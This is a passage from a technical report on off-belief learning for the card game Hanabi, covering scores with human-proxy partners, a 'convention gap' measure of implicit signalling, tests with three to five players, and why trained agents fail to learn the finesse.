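|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
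| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions (100 games) | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 games) | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. Other-Play's mean score is five points below its median, which suggests that many of its games ended at or near zero. Off-belief learning's mean and median are close together.

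This lead depends on human games being scarce. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone built from the full collection of human games, and that best response scored 22.59 with the proxies. Methods that used only the public games had too little data to catch up.

An agent also didn't need to predict human moves especially well to be a good partner. Off-belief learning had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 1.33 on unseen human games. The plain clone predicted them much better, with an error of 0.86, but scored only 2.12 points with the proxies.

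The score of 21.04 with the proxies is higher than the 16.76 with Clone Bot, but the two are hard to compare because the proxies learned from different players and make fewer blunders. The level-4 agents that Chirra and colleagues tested scored 19.70 with the proxies but 5.19 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that Hanabi players built to follow the H-Group conventions. The proxies may be more forgiving, since Dizdarević and colleagues explain that their networks take the whole game into account and can respond when a partner does something unexpected. They leave games between the proxies and real people to future work, so it is unclear which of these scores best predicts how the agents would do with a human partner.

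### From literal hints to conventions

Nobody taught the off-belief learning agents any conventions. The ones they use at higher levels come from the way level 1 plays.

A level-1 agent knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. For about another 28%, it knows only the rank. Hu and colleagues found that many of these cards were safe to play whatever their colour, as any 1 is at the start of the game. Identifying cards so thoroughly uses up hint tokens. Late in the game, when few tokens are left, the agent sometimes plays a card it knows nothing about, but it stops taking this risk when the team is down to its last life.

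Level 1 agents first hint at either colour or rank, whichever is more likely to leave their partner with a playable card, and higher levels build on this order. Suppose the red stack has reached 2, the other four stacks are empty, and no other relevant cards are in view. Each hint would point at only one card.

- **The partner holds the red 3.** The hint "red" leaves eight possible cards, of which two are red 3s, so the card is playable with probability 25%. The hint "3" leaves ten possible cards, again with two red 3s, for a probability of 20%. Level 1 names the colour first.
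- **The partner holds a green 1.** The hint "green" makes the card playable with probability 30%. The hint "1" leaves fourteen possible cards, and twelve of them are playable, for a probability of 86%. Level 1 names the rank first.

Level 2 learns this pattern because its belief model trains on games between level-1 players. If its partner starts with "red", a level-2 player can raise its estimate that the card is the red 3 above 25%. If its partner starts with "green", the card is probably not a green 1, because a level-1 player would have named the rank. The level-1 sender was only trying to identify cards efficiently, but its colour hints gain a meaning that depends on the state of the stacks, and later levels reinforce that meaning.

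### The convention gap

A rising score does not show how much of this extra meaning the agents use. Fukushima and colleagues estimate its effect with a measure they call the convention gap. For each play i, they calculate p̂ᵢ, the probability that the play will fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They set yᵢ to 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over N plays,

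gap = (1/N) Σᵢ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ.

The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one, in percentage points. A positive gap means plays succeed more often than expected from the literal information.

In one example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that it is not a 1. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. Excluding the cards the player can see, eight possibilities remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, one blue 5 and two blue 4s. Three of the eight are playable, so the play fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays like this and only 10 failed, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points. The full calculation also uses hints about the other cards in the player's hand, since they limit what this card could be.

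Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to agents that Hu and colleagues released, including level 5, which does not appear in the original results. One agent from each level played 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
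| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

From level 1 to level 5, the agents choose plays that look three times as risky, yet they fail less than half as often.

The researchers prove that the gap averages zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player acts only on what it has seen in the game. The simulated games satisfy the first and third conditions, so a lasting gap there means the partner's choices revealed something about the hidden cards beyond their literal content.

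A positive gap does not mean that the player understood why its partner chose those hints. In another simulation, a simple bot that played the card it had just received a hint about had a gap of 15.5 percentage points, because its partner gave hints about playable cards. Level 1 can have a small positive gap in the same way. Its players choose hints for good reasons, which improves the plays that follow even though the receiver ignores those reasons.

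Positive and negative gaps can cancel out, so a gap of zero does not prove that partners convey nothing extra either. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was 0.1 percentage points, but the gap was −19.5 points for cards without a hint and +2.5 points for cards with one.

The human pairs have a larger gap than level 5 but average fewer points per game (18.52 compared with 24.16), so a larger gap does not indicate better play. The human players take greater risks and fail about twice as often. Their average also includes games that scored zero because the team lost all three lives.

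The gap between predicted and actual failure rates depends on both players. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 games in which people played with one of three rule-based programs. The predicted failure rate for the cards people played was similar with all three, at 38% to 41%. With a program that chose hints to prompt particular actions and interpreted the human's hints in the same way, 14.4% of the human's plays failed, which was 24.1 percentage points below the predicted rate. With a program that simply gave new information about cards, 34.4% failed, only 6.2 points below the predicted rate. The difference between programs persisted when the researchers compared games by the same person.

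### The main convention

Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays by situation to find the source of the gap. At level 5, about three-quarters of it comes from cards that a player plays immediately after its partner names their colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, so based on literal information these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% of them do.

Such plays make up 18.1% of the total at level 1, with a gap of 1.0 percentage point, and 40.4% at level 5, with a gap of 40.3 points. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that, to a first approximation, the hierarchy gradually adopts the single rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The level-5 gap for cards played right after a rank hint is only 11.9 points. This supports the explanation for the falling scores with Rank Bot, which uses rank hints to mark playable cards.

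The convention lets the agents play cards after fewer hints. From level 1 to level 5, the share of played cards with exactly one hint rises from 39% to 61%, while the share with two or more falls from 56% to 38%.

Its form also changes from level to level. The researchers fitted decision trees to find which fact about a play best predicted how far its outcome would differ from the literal prediction. At levels 2 and 3, the best predictor was whether the card was the newest in the player's hand. At level 4, it was whether the card had received one colour hint and nothing else, and at level 5, whether all the card's hints had been about colour. Timing mattered less at level 5. When a level-5 player waited at least one turn before playing a card it knew only by colour, the gap was about 62 percentage points, higher than for an immediate play. The partner may have conveyed more by not correcting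 the plan in the meantime.

A missing hint can also be informative. When level 1 plays its newest card without a hint about it, the play fails 13.9 percentage points more often than predicted. Its partner tends to point out playable cards, so a card it hasn't hinted at is probably less likely to be playable than it seems. Level 1 can't make that inference. At level 5, such plays fail 23.5 percentage points less often than predicted, perhaps because the agent has learned when a missing hint means that a card is safe to play.

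The gap is largest in the middle of the game. At level 5, it is 6.8 percentage points in the first five turns, peaks at 36.7 around turn 20, and falls to about 5 near the end. The actual failure rate stays between 1.9% and 3.2% throughout, so the changes come from how risky the chosen plays look. Early in the game, players can often rely on the literal content of a hint, since every 1 is playable when the stacks are empty.

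If each level extends the conventions of the one below, agents at different levels should still understand one another. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by pairing each of five level-2 agents with each of five level-5 agents. The 25 pairs averaged 22.84 points, while pairs of level-4 and level-5 agents averaged 23.80.

Level 1 is the exception, averaging 18.62 points with level 5 but 21.09 with itself. Level 5 still treated colour hints as instructions to play, although level 1 often gave them only to identify a card. In one set of these games, the resulting plays failed 13.3% of the time. An agent with more conventions can therefore be a worse partner for a player who gives literal hints.

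The conventions are also much the same across training runs. The level-5 gap had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across the five agents, and the situations where the runs differed most each accounted for less than 1% of plays. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, in which the conventions develop from the reasons for giving hints at level 1.

### Where human players differ

The human gap of 26.16 percentage points comes from games on hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar gap of 27.62 points in 1,752 of the public AH2AC2 games, which come from the same community but do not overlap with the first set.

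Further evidence suggests that these players use what their partners' choices convey. Fukushima and colleagues identified the card that looked safest from the literal information on every turn when someone played a card. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card the person chose failed 5.3% of the time.

People and agents have similar gaps in common situations. For a card played immediately after a colour hint, the human gap is 40.9 percentage points, almost the same as level 5's. Across all conventions that both groups share, human play is not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

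Most of the remaining difference comes from hints about one card that signal the player to play another, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference. Plays that immediately follow a colour hint about a different card make up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level-5 plays. The gap is 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5.

The clearest examples are 193 plays in which a human played a card that had received no hint, just after their partner named the colour of another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The pattern matches a convention that the site's community teaches, a two-player relative of the finesse. Under this convention, the player plays the card in a specified position instead of the card that the hint points at.

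Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to represent such a hint because it interprets each action as the choice of a fixed earlier policy, but this seems too strong. The belief B_π₀ covers the whole hand, so a hint about one card can change the estimated value of another if π₀'s choice of hint depended on both. The problem is more likely that no lower level gives hints for this purpose, so the next level has nothing to learn from.

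Adding levels may not help describe human play. When the researchers modeled it as a mixture of levels 1 to 5, the fit kept moving toward the deepest level allowed. In 16 of the 20 situations they compared, the human gap was larger than the gap at any level.

People on the site also don't need to play together many times to coordinate. Among pairs who appeared together only once, with at most two games each in the collection, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. They appear to arrive with shared conventions, whereas level-1 agents from separate runs coordinate with almost no conventions and have a gap of 1.22.

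Rare conventions like indirect reference can disappear when researchers replace people with human proxies. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level-5 partner. The clone kept the common colour convention, but its gap for indirect reference through colour hints was −5.7 percentage points. The AH2AC2 proxies learned from about 60 times as many games and had further training, so they may have kept more human conventions, but the researchers did not test them. An agent could score well with a proxy and still misunderstand this kind of hint from a person.

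### Blocking the conventions

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much level 5 depends on its conventions by preventing it from using them. Whenever the agent's preferred move was a play of a chosen type, they made it take its next choice instead. They compared the results on the same 1,000 deals.

The researchers first blocked the agents from playing a card immediately after the partner named its colour, and the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays later. The share of plays that used a card hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and these plays failed no more often than before. When the researchers stopped the agents from ever playing a card known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 3.5.

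They then sorted plays into narrower categories, using details such as the card's position and the number of hint tokens left, and blocked the eight categories that contributed most to the gap. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when each was blocked separately and the losses were added up.

Blocking a category of plays lowers the score partly because it disrupts the game, whatever the category means. To estimate this effect, the researchers blocked plays at random equally often. The largest category made up 12.6% of all plays and had a gap of 57 percentage points, but blocking it lowered the score by only 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. The remaining 0.12 points could be due to chance.

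The agents lose little when one category is unavailable because they can use the same information in another way, often by playing the card on a later turn. Blocking several categories together also removes some of these alternatives, so a category's contribution to the gap is a poor guide to how much the team needs it. With all eight blocked, the gap was still 14.3 percentage points. These agents could not retrain, and a team that could adapt to the restrictions might lose fewer points.

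## Does the method still work with three or more players?

Researchers have mostly tested off-belief learning with two players, but the theory also applies to more. Hu and colleagues state that, with any number of agents, π₀ and the temperature determine a single policy. The proof works backward through the histories of all the acting players, so it does not depend on how many there are.

The other proofs also work with three or more players. The guarantee about scores comes from switching the team to the new policy one turn at a time, and it doesn't matter whose turn it is. The allowance for softmax errors grows, because a player with more teammates has more possible hints. A Hanabi player has up to 20 possible moves in a two-player game, 30 in a three-player game and 48 in a five-player game. The most that a single choice can lose is therefore about 1.5T with two players, 1.8T with three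 and 2.1T with five.

The equilibrium result is less reassuring in larger teams because it limits only what one player can gain by changing its policy, and larger teams contain more groups that might gain by changing their policies together. A team of two contains one group of two or more players, a team of three contains four, and a team of five contains 26. The finesse, a Hanabi move that needs at least three players, is an example of a joint policy change.

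### One round with three players

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take turns in that order and all the stacks are empty. Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is a 1, and Ben plays it. Ann and Ben can both see Cara's hand, and either could have given her a hint instead, so both of their choices could tell her something about her cards.

Cara's belief that she holds a particular hand h is

B(h) ∝ P(h) × π₀(Ann's hint | Ann's history if Cara holds h) × π₀(Ben's play | Ben's history if Cara holds h).

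Here P(h) is the probability of hand h given the cards in view. Cara can see the other two hands, so once she imagines a hand for herself, she can work out everything Ann and Ben have seen.

At level 1, π₀ is random, so the last two factors are the same for every hand and drop out. Cara learns that the team has one fewer hint token and that a 1 is on the table. She learns nothing from Ben's playing the card in response to Ann's hint. If the cards now in view give her newest card a 30% chance of being playable, her estimate stays at 30%.

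At level 2, Cara interprets both actions as those of level-1 players. Suppose a level-1 Ann would give Ben this hint with probability 0.4 if Cara's newest card were playable and 0.6 if it were not. A level-1 Ben would then play his card with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Ann's hint lowers Cara's estimate from 30% to 22%, and Ben's play lowers it further:

(0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 15%.

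Cara still assumes that Ben took Ann's hint literally, as a level-1 player would. A level-3 Cara would allow that Ben may have drawn his own conclusions from Ann's choice, because her reference policy is level 2.

Seeing Ben's hand also helps Cara judge why Ann gave him a hint. If Ben was about to discard a card the team badly needed, Ann would probably have given the hint whatever Cara held, so Cara can infer little about her own cards from it. Judging the reason for a hint is harder in a two-player game, where every hint a player receives is about cards that player can't see.

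As in two-player Hanabi, a hint from a reference policy that chooses uniformly among legal moves reveals slightly more than the literal facts. The number of hints Ann could give depends partly on Cara's hand, so even a hint to Ben can change Cara's belief about her own cards. Suppose Ann has ten possible plays and discards, and Ben's hand allows eight hints. If Cara's hand allows ten more hints, Ann gives any particular hint with probability 1/28. If it allows only four, the probability is 1/22. The hint therefore multiplies the odds of the four-hint hand relative to the ten-hint hand by 1.27. The factor was 1.43 for the same two hands in the two-player example, because Ann had fewer other moves.

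### What grows with each extra player

Larger teams make training slower. To calculate the target for Ann's move, the program has to continue the imagined game until her next turn. With three players, the target is

r_Ann + r_Ben + r_Cara + max_a Q(a | Ann's next history),

where each r is the reward for one player's move. The program has to simulate one reply per target with two players, two with three players and four with five. Ben and Cara can both see the hand that the program has drawn for Ann, so it has to update what each of them sees before choosing their replies.

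Games with more players tend to be shorter, which offsets some of this work. The human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 65 turns with two players and 58 with three. At those lengths, a program would simulate about 65 replies per two-player game and 116 per three-player game.

The belief model's task does not grow in the same way, because the model still draws only the acting player's hand. Each player also sees more of the deck, since the other hands hold 5 cards in total at the start of a two-player game, 10 with three players and 16 with five. In games of four or five players, each hand has four cards instead of five, which reduces the number of ways to fill a hand from nearly ten million to about 390,000. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu and colleagues used only two-player games but described the extension to any number of players as straightforward.

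With three players, the mismatch between the training target and the definition of off-belief learning involves two replies, Ben's and Cara's, instead of one. Nobody seems to have measured whether the mismatch matters more in larger teams.

A designer also has to train a separate hierarchy for each team size. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, explain that Hanabi networks usually take a fixed list of bits as input and produce one value for each possible move. A third player adds another hand to the input and ten hints to the output, so a two-player network no longer fits the game. The researchers avoided this by describing the game and each move in text, so one network can play with two to five players. They trained it by self-play, and there seems to be no version trained with off-belief learning.

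Sudhakar and colleagues also write that off-belief learning is "unable to generalize to higher player settings", which is true of a trained two-player network but not of the method. They mistakenly say that the original experiments covered only two players, but an appendix to the 2021 paper reports three-player results.

In games with simultaneous moves, designers have to agree on an order of moves to keep the result unique. Two players can move in two orders, three in six and five in 120. Adding a player can also lead the team to a worse result. For example, suppose each player secretly chooses between a small job and a shared job. Each small job earns the team 4 points. The shared job earns 15 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise.

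Suppose π₀ is random and the temperature is close to zero. With two players, the second player expects the shared job to earn 15/2 = 7.5 points, so it chooses that job. The first player predicts this and chooses it too, and they earn 15. With three players, the last player expects the shared job to earn only 15/4 = 3.75, so it takes a small job. The other two predict this and do the same, and the team earns 12. At later levels, the last player assumes that the others have taken small jobs, so the team never reaches 15.

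### The 2021 test with three players

Hu and colleagues trained ten three-player agents with each method. For cross-play, they formed teams of agents from three different runs, which they found harder than teaming two copies of one agent with an agent from another run. Each team played 5,000 games.

The agents also played with a three-player Clone Bot, which was trained on 113,900 human games, less than half the number used for the two-player bot. Three copies of this bot average 17.46 points, compared with 21.01 for two copies of the two-player bot. The last column of the table gives the average score, with its standard error, across teams of two agents and one Clone Bot and teams of one agent and two Clone Bots.

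| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 ± 0.25 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 ± 0.42 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 ± 0.48 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 ± 0.47 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 ± 0.47 |

Other-Play has the highest self-play score and the lowest cross-play score. Even level 1 of off-belief learning beats it by three points in cross-play. Other-Play's gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 2.4 points with two players to 6.6 with three, while the gap for level 4 of off-belief learning stays at about a third of a point.

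Arbitrary conventions should hurt larger teams more, because every player has to share them. If each training run settled on one of two equally common codes, two players from separate runs would share a code half the time, three a quarter of the time, and five one time in sixteen. The team also shares its three lives, so one player who misreads hints can end the game for everyone.

Forkel and colleagues later trained agents with independent PPO (IPPO), a standard form of self-play, using a weak reward for varied behaviour. The agents' self-play scores stayed above 24 with any number of players, but their cross-play scores fell from 15.45 with two players to 3.57 with three and about 0.3 with four or five.

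The scores with Clone Bot are less clear. Off-belief learning scores highest at level 2 and 0.21 points lower at level 4, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.67, so the data do not support a decline. They also don't show the steady improvement seen in two-player games. Comparing the levels within each run might reveal a smaller effect, but the paper gives only averages. The advantage over Other-Play is better supported. At level 2 it is 1.91 points, about three and a half times its standard error.

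### A missing entry in the human-proxy benchmark

AH2AC2, the benchmark on which off-belief learning ranked first with two players, also has a three-player version. Dizdarević and colleagues could not include off-belief learning in it because they had no trained three-player agents. They built the proxies from 46,525 human games and gave entrants 1,221 games to train on. The first results were:

| Method | Mean score with proxies | Median score |
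|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions (100 games) | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 games) | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 14.03 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 12.87 | 18 |
| Best response to a clone | 11.89 | 12 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | 11.55 | 6 |
| Ordinary self-play | 6.34 | 0 |
| Clone | 3.31 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, has the highest average, but its lead over the improved clone is only 0.59 points, and it played 100 games while the other methods played 1,000. Its mean is well below its median, which suggests that many of its games ended at or near zero. When scores vary that much, an average over 100 games could easily be off by a point.

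None of these methods comes close to the proxies' own average of 20.86. A best response to a clone trained on all the human games scored 18.80, so better results are possible with more data. With only the public games, the same approach did well in the two-player benchmark (19.41) but scored just 11.89 here.

The three-player proxies are also a less certain substitute for people. Before the researchers improved them through self-play, the two clones scored zero in 76% and 66% of their games. The finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.34%, and their average scores were about 14 and 16 points higher. Much of their skill therefore comes from self-play, although a penalty kept their choices close to the clones'. They match a human player's move 43% or 44% of the time, compared with 63% for the two-player proxies. Part of this difference is expected, since a three-player game offers more possible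 moves.

### Newer scores with three to five players

Forkel and colleagues have since trained four agents for the three-player game, up to level 4, with their own version of off-belief learning. The agents averaged 24.48 points in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play. Their cross-play average is almost 1.5 points higher than that of the 2021 agents at the same level. The lower scores in 2021 therefore came from how the researchers trained the agents, not from a limit of the method with three players. The new agents could now be used to fill the gap in AH2AC2, but no one has published a result.

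Off-belief learning no longer has a clear lead in three-player cross-play. With a stronger reward for varied behaviour, IPPO scored 24.55 using the same kind of network as the off-belief learning agents and 24.28 using an ordinary LSTM. This 0.27-point difference between networks is larger than the 0.08-point difference between the better IPPO version and off-belief learning.

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported scores for three to five players. They tested IPPO, coding agents and hybrids. Coding agents are language models that write and revise a program to play the game. Hybrids are networks trained by self-play to favour the moves of a coding agent's program. The table shows cross-play scores and scores with Will-Hanabi, the bot that follows the H-Group conventions.

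| Method | Three players: cross-play | With Will-Hanabi | Four players: cross-play | With Will-Hanabi | Five players: cross-play | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.59 | 7.18 | 24.43 | 8.85 | 23.60 | 11.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.19 | 11.94 | 19.71 | 14.34 | 18.92 | 15.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 22.41 | 22.72 | 22.45 | 22.40 | 21.64 | 20.91 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra | 24.34 | 22.91 | 24.10 | 22.28 | 23.03 | 20.03 |

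IPPO has the best cross-play score at every team size but the worst score with Will-Hanabi. In three-player games, it scores 17 points less with the bot than with agents from its own training method. Three-player off-belief learning agents would probably also do badly with the bot, as the two-player agents did. Chirra and colleagues did not test off-belief learning with more than two players, so Clone Bot is the only human-like partner with a published three-player score for the method.

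There appears to be no published test of off-belief learning with four or five players. Forkel and colleagues trained only IPPO for those games because of limited computing power. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) includes a four-player cross-play test, but that test compares IPPO with a method that randomly makes one player an adversary during training.

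Filling this gap would take a lot of computing time. On one GPU, an IPPO run took more than 80 hours with four players and more than 100 with five. If off-belief learning again took about four times as long as IPPO, as it did with three players, a single run would take at least 13 days with four players and nearly 17 with five. It could take even longer, because with more players the program has to simulate more replies for every target.

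## Why does it miss moves that need two players to deviate together?

In Hanabi games with at least three players, one player can give a hint that looks like a blunder, and a second player then has to work out the reason for it and play a card that nobody has mentioned. Hanabi players call this move the finesse, and no reinforcement-learning agent has been seen to make it without human help.

### The finesse, card by card

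This position is simplified from one that Bard and colleagues describe. Ann, Ben and Cara take turns in that order. The red stack is empty, and the white 2 is the only 2 that anyone could play now. Ben's newest card is the red 1 and Cara holds the red 2, but neither has received a hint about these cards.

1. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2.
2. Cara assumes that Ann wants her to play it, so she takes it for the white 2. If she played it now, the team would lose a life.
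3. Ben moves before Cara. He can see that her card is the red 2, and he knows that Ann can see it too. Ann's hint seems to make no sense.
4. The hint would make sense if Ben held the red 1 and played it before Cara's turn. He plays his newest card without knowing its colour or rank.
5. The card is the red 1. Cara plays her 2, which now fits on the red stack.

Ann has used one hint token and the team has played two cards. Hinting at each card directly would have taken at least two. But the move works only if Ann and Ben both do something unusual. If Ben ignores the hint and discards, Cara's card fails.

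Ben can infer from Ann's hint that he holds the red 1, but not where it is. Experienced players use a rule for this, described in H-Group's *The Finesse*, a guide for human players. Ben should play the leftmost card that has not received a hint, which is usually his newest, but first check whether a card he already has a hint about could be the red 1. He should act immediately, even if he has another good move. In H-Group's example, the hint is about a red 4 and the second player holds the red 3. If that player discards instead of playing the red 3, the third player will believe that the red 4 is the red 3.

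H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* presents the finesse as one case of a general promise. A player who hints that a card should be played promises that the team holds any cards that must come before it. Players sometimes break this promise on purpose with a bluff. Ben plays his newest card expecting the red 1, but it turns out to be a different playable card. Cara sees that it does not connect to hers, so she keeps her card.

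### Deviations that explain themselves

*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) treats the finesse as an example of a self-explaining deviation. This is an action that would normally be a mistake, taken so that a teammate will realise the situation is not normal. Their everyday example is someone who calls an emergency line and orders a pizza. The dispatcher first says it is the wrong number, then realises that the caller is in danger and can't speak freely.

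The formal definition starts from a blueprint, a policy π that all the players know and normally expect one another to follow. Alice has private information s₁, and b is the belief that she and Bob share based on what they both know. A pair of actions, a₁ for Alice and a₂ for Bob, is a self-explaining deviation if it meets three conditions:

- Given what Alice knows, the pair is worth at least as much as following the blueprint: q_π(b, s₁, a₁, a₂) ≥ q_π(b, s₁).
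- Alice would almost never choose a₁ under the blueprint, so Bob can tell that she has departed from it.
- Bob can work out a₂ from b and a₁ alone, without any private information of his own.

The researchers' trampoline-and-tiger game illustrates such a move with two players. Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands below, next to a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which, but Bob can't. Alice decides whether to jump, and Bob sees her choice before deciding whether to pull the lever. Alice gets down safely only if she jumps and Bob releases the trampoline. Any other jump kills her, and if Bob releases the tiger, it eats him.

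The best plan is for Alice to jump only when there is a trampoline and for Bob to pull the lever only when she jumps. With a 10% chance of a trampoline and 1 point for getting down safely, this plan earns 0.1 points on average. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, they earn nothing, but neither can do better by changing alone.

Off-belief learning can settle on this second outcome. Suppose each death costs 10 points, the reference policy is random and the temperature is close to zero. A level-1 Bob who sees Alice jump treats the jump as random, so he still puts the chance of a trampoline at 10%. If he leaves the lever alone, Alice dies and the team loses 10 points. If he pulls it, the expected result is

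0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.9,

because a tiger would leave them both dead. Bob leaves the lever alone. Alice predicts this and stays on the balcony.

Ordinary self-play usually gets stuck in the same place. Hu, Sokota and colleagues ran the standard methods MAPPO 20 times and QMIX 24 times with different settings. The agents quickly learned to avoid the deaths in every run, but they found the best plan within 500,000 steps in only two MAPPO runs and no QMIX runs. The researchers do not report testing off-belief learning on this game.

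Bard and colleagues had described the underlying problem in 2019. Learning programs usually explore by changing one action at a time, but a signal's value depends on how teammates interpret it, and they will not interpret a new signal correctly the first time an agent tries it. A jump therefore appears to be a very bad move if a program tries it while Bob still ignores jumps.

### What trained agents do with a finesse

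Hu, Sokota and colleagues also looked for finesses in three-player Hanabi. They had four kinds of agent each play 1,000 games with copies of themselves, and picked out every turn on which a finesse was possible. On these turns, the next player's newest card was playable, the third player held a card that would become playable after it, and neither card had received a hint.

The researchers then forced the first two moves, making Ann give the hint and Ben play his newest card. They checked whether Cara played the card Ann had pointed out.

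| Agent | Chances for a finesse | Cara completed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1,375 | 597 | 43.42% |
| Other-Play | 1,537 | 512 | 33.31% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 1,100 | 356 | 32.36% |
| Clone of human players | 1,376 | 1,183 | 85.97% |

Cara has the easiest part, since the card is playable by the time she moves and she only has to take the hint as an instruction, but the level-5 agent played it less than a third of the time. A lower rate may reflect an agent's conventions rather than worse reasoning, because each agent has its own, and a hint that means "play this card" to a human may mean something else to the agent. For example, the off-belief learning agents studied in two-player games treat colour hints as instructions to play much more consistently than rank hints. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of hint.

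Without forced moves, none of the three reinforcement-learning agents made a finesse. The clone had learned from human games to play the card it received a hint about, but it started a finesse only once in the 1,183 situations where its Cara would have completed it. Using this clone as the reference policy for off-belief learning would therefore probably not be enough to teach the finesse.

### Why another level may not help

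Higher levels of off-belief learning can turn a small habit into a convention. The following game, invented for this report, shows when adding levels eventually produces a move like the finesse and when it does not.

Ann sees whether Ben's card is good, which it is with probability 0.2. Ben can't see it. Ann may give Cara a hint about a card that will become playable only if Ben first plays a good card. Cara always obeys a hint. Ben then plays his card or passes. The shared scores are:

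| | Ben plays a good card | Ben plays a bad card | Ben passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann hints to Cara | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Ann does not hint | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The best plan is for Ann to hint only when Ben's card is good and for Ben to play only after a hint. It earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average.

Suppose Ann has hinted and Ben thinks his card is good with probability p. Playing is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 and passing is worth −1, so he should play if p is above 0.25. A level-1 Ben assumes that Ann hints at random, so his estimate stays at 0.2. He passes, because playing is worth only −1.2. He also passes without a hint, because playing is then worth −0.6. A hint would only make Cara's card fail, so Ann has no reason to give one, and the team scores 0.

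A level-2 Ben assumes that a hint comes from a level-1 Ann, who hints only by mistake. His conclusion about his card depends on whether she makes that mistake more often when the card is good.

At T = 0.05, she does. A level-1 Ben plays by mistake after 1.8% of hints, which helps if his card is good and hurts if it is bad. For Ann, hinting is therefore worth

−1 + 3 × 0.018 ≈ −0.946 if the card is good, and

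−1 − 0.018 = −1.018 if it is bad.

Both are worse than not hinting, but the mistake costs 0.072 points less when the card is good. The softmax makes Ann e^(0.072/0.05) ≈ 4.2 times as likely to make it in that case. Ben's belief after a hint is then

(0.2 × 4.2) / (0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.51.

This is above 0.25, so a level-2 Ben plays. Ann expects this and hints whenever his card is good, so the team has found the best plan.

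At T = 0.02, a level-1 Ben plays by mistake after fewer than one hint in 20,000. Ann's mistake now lowers the expected score by almost the same amount whether his card is good or bad, so it reveals almost nothing about the card. Ben's belief that the card is good is 0.20, so he passes.

| Temperature | Level-2 Ben's belief after a hint | Level-3 Ben's belief after a hint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
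| 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.00 | Team finds the plan at level 2 |
| 0.03 | 0.23 | 1.00 | Team finds the plan at level 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Team never finds the plan |

More levels can therefore help, but only in a narrow range of temperatures. At T = 0.03, a level-2 Ben still usually passes, but he plays by mistake often enough to make the level-2 Ann's mistakes very informative. At T = 0.02, the belief levels off at about 0.202 however many levels the designer adds. Lowering the temperature limits how much a round of off-belief learning can reduce the team's score, but it also removes the mistakes that could have led to the finesse.

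These calculations are exact, and a program that learns from samples would do worse. Even at T = 0.05, a level-1 Ann gives the hint only about once in 420 million games, so a learned belief model would probably have no examples of it in its training data. Making Ann explore more at random would not solve this, because she would hint equally often with good and bad cards, and Ben's belief would stay close to 0.2.

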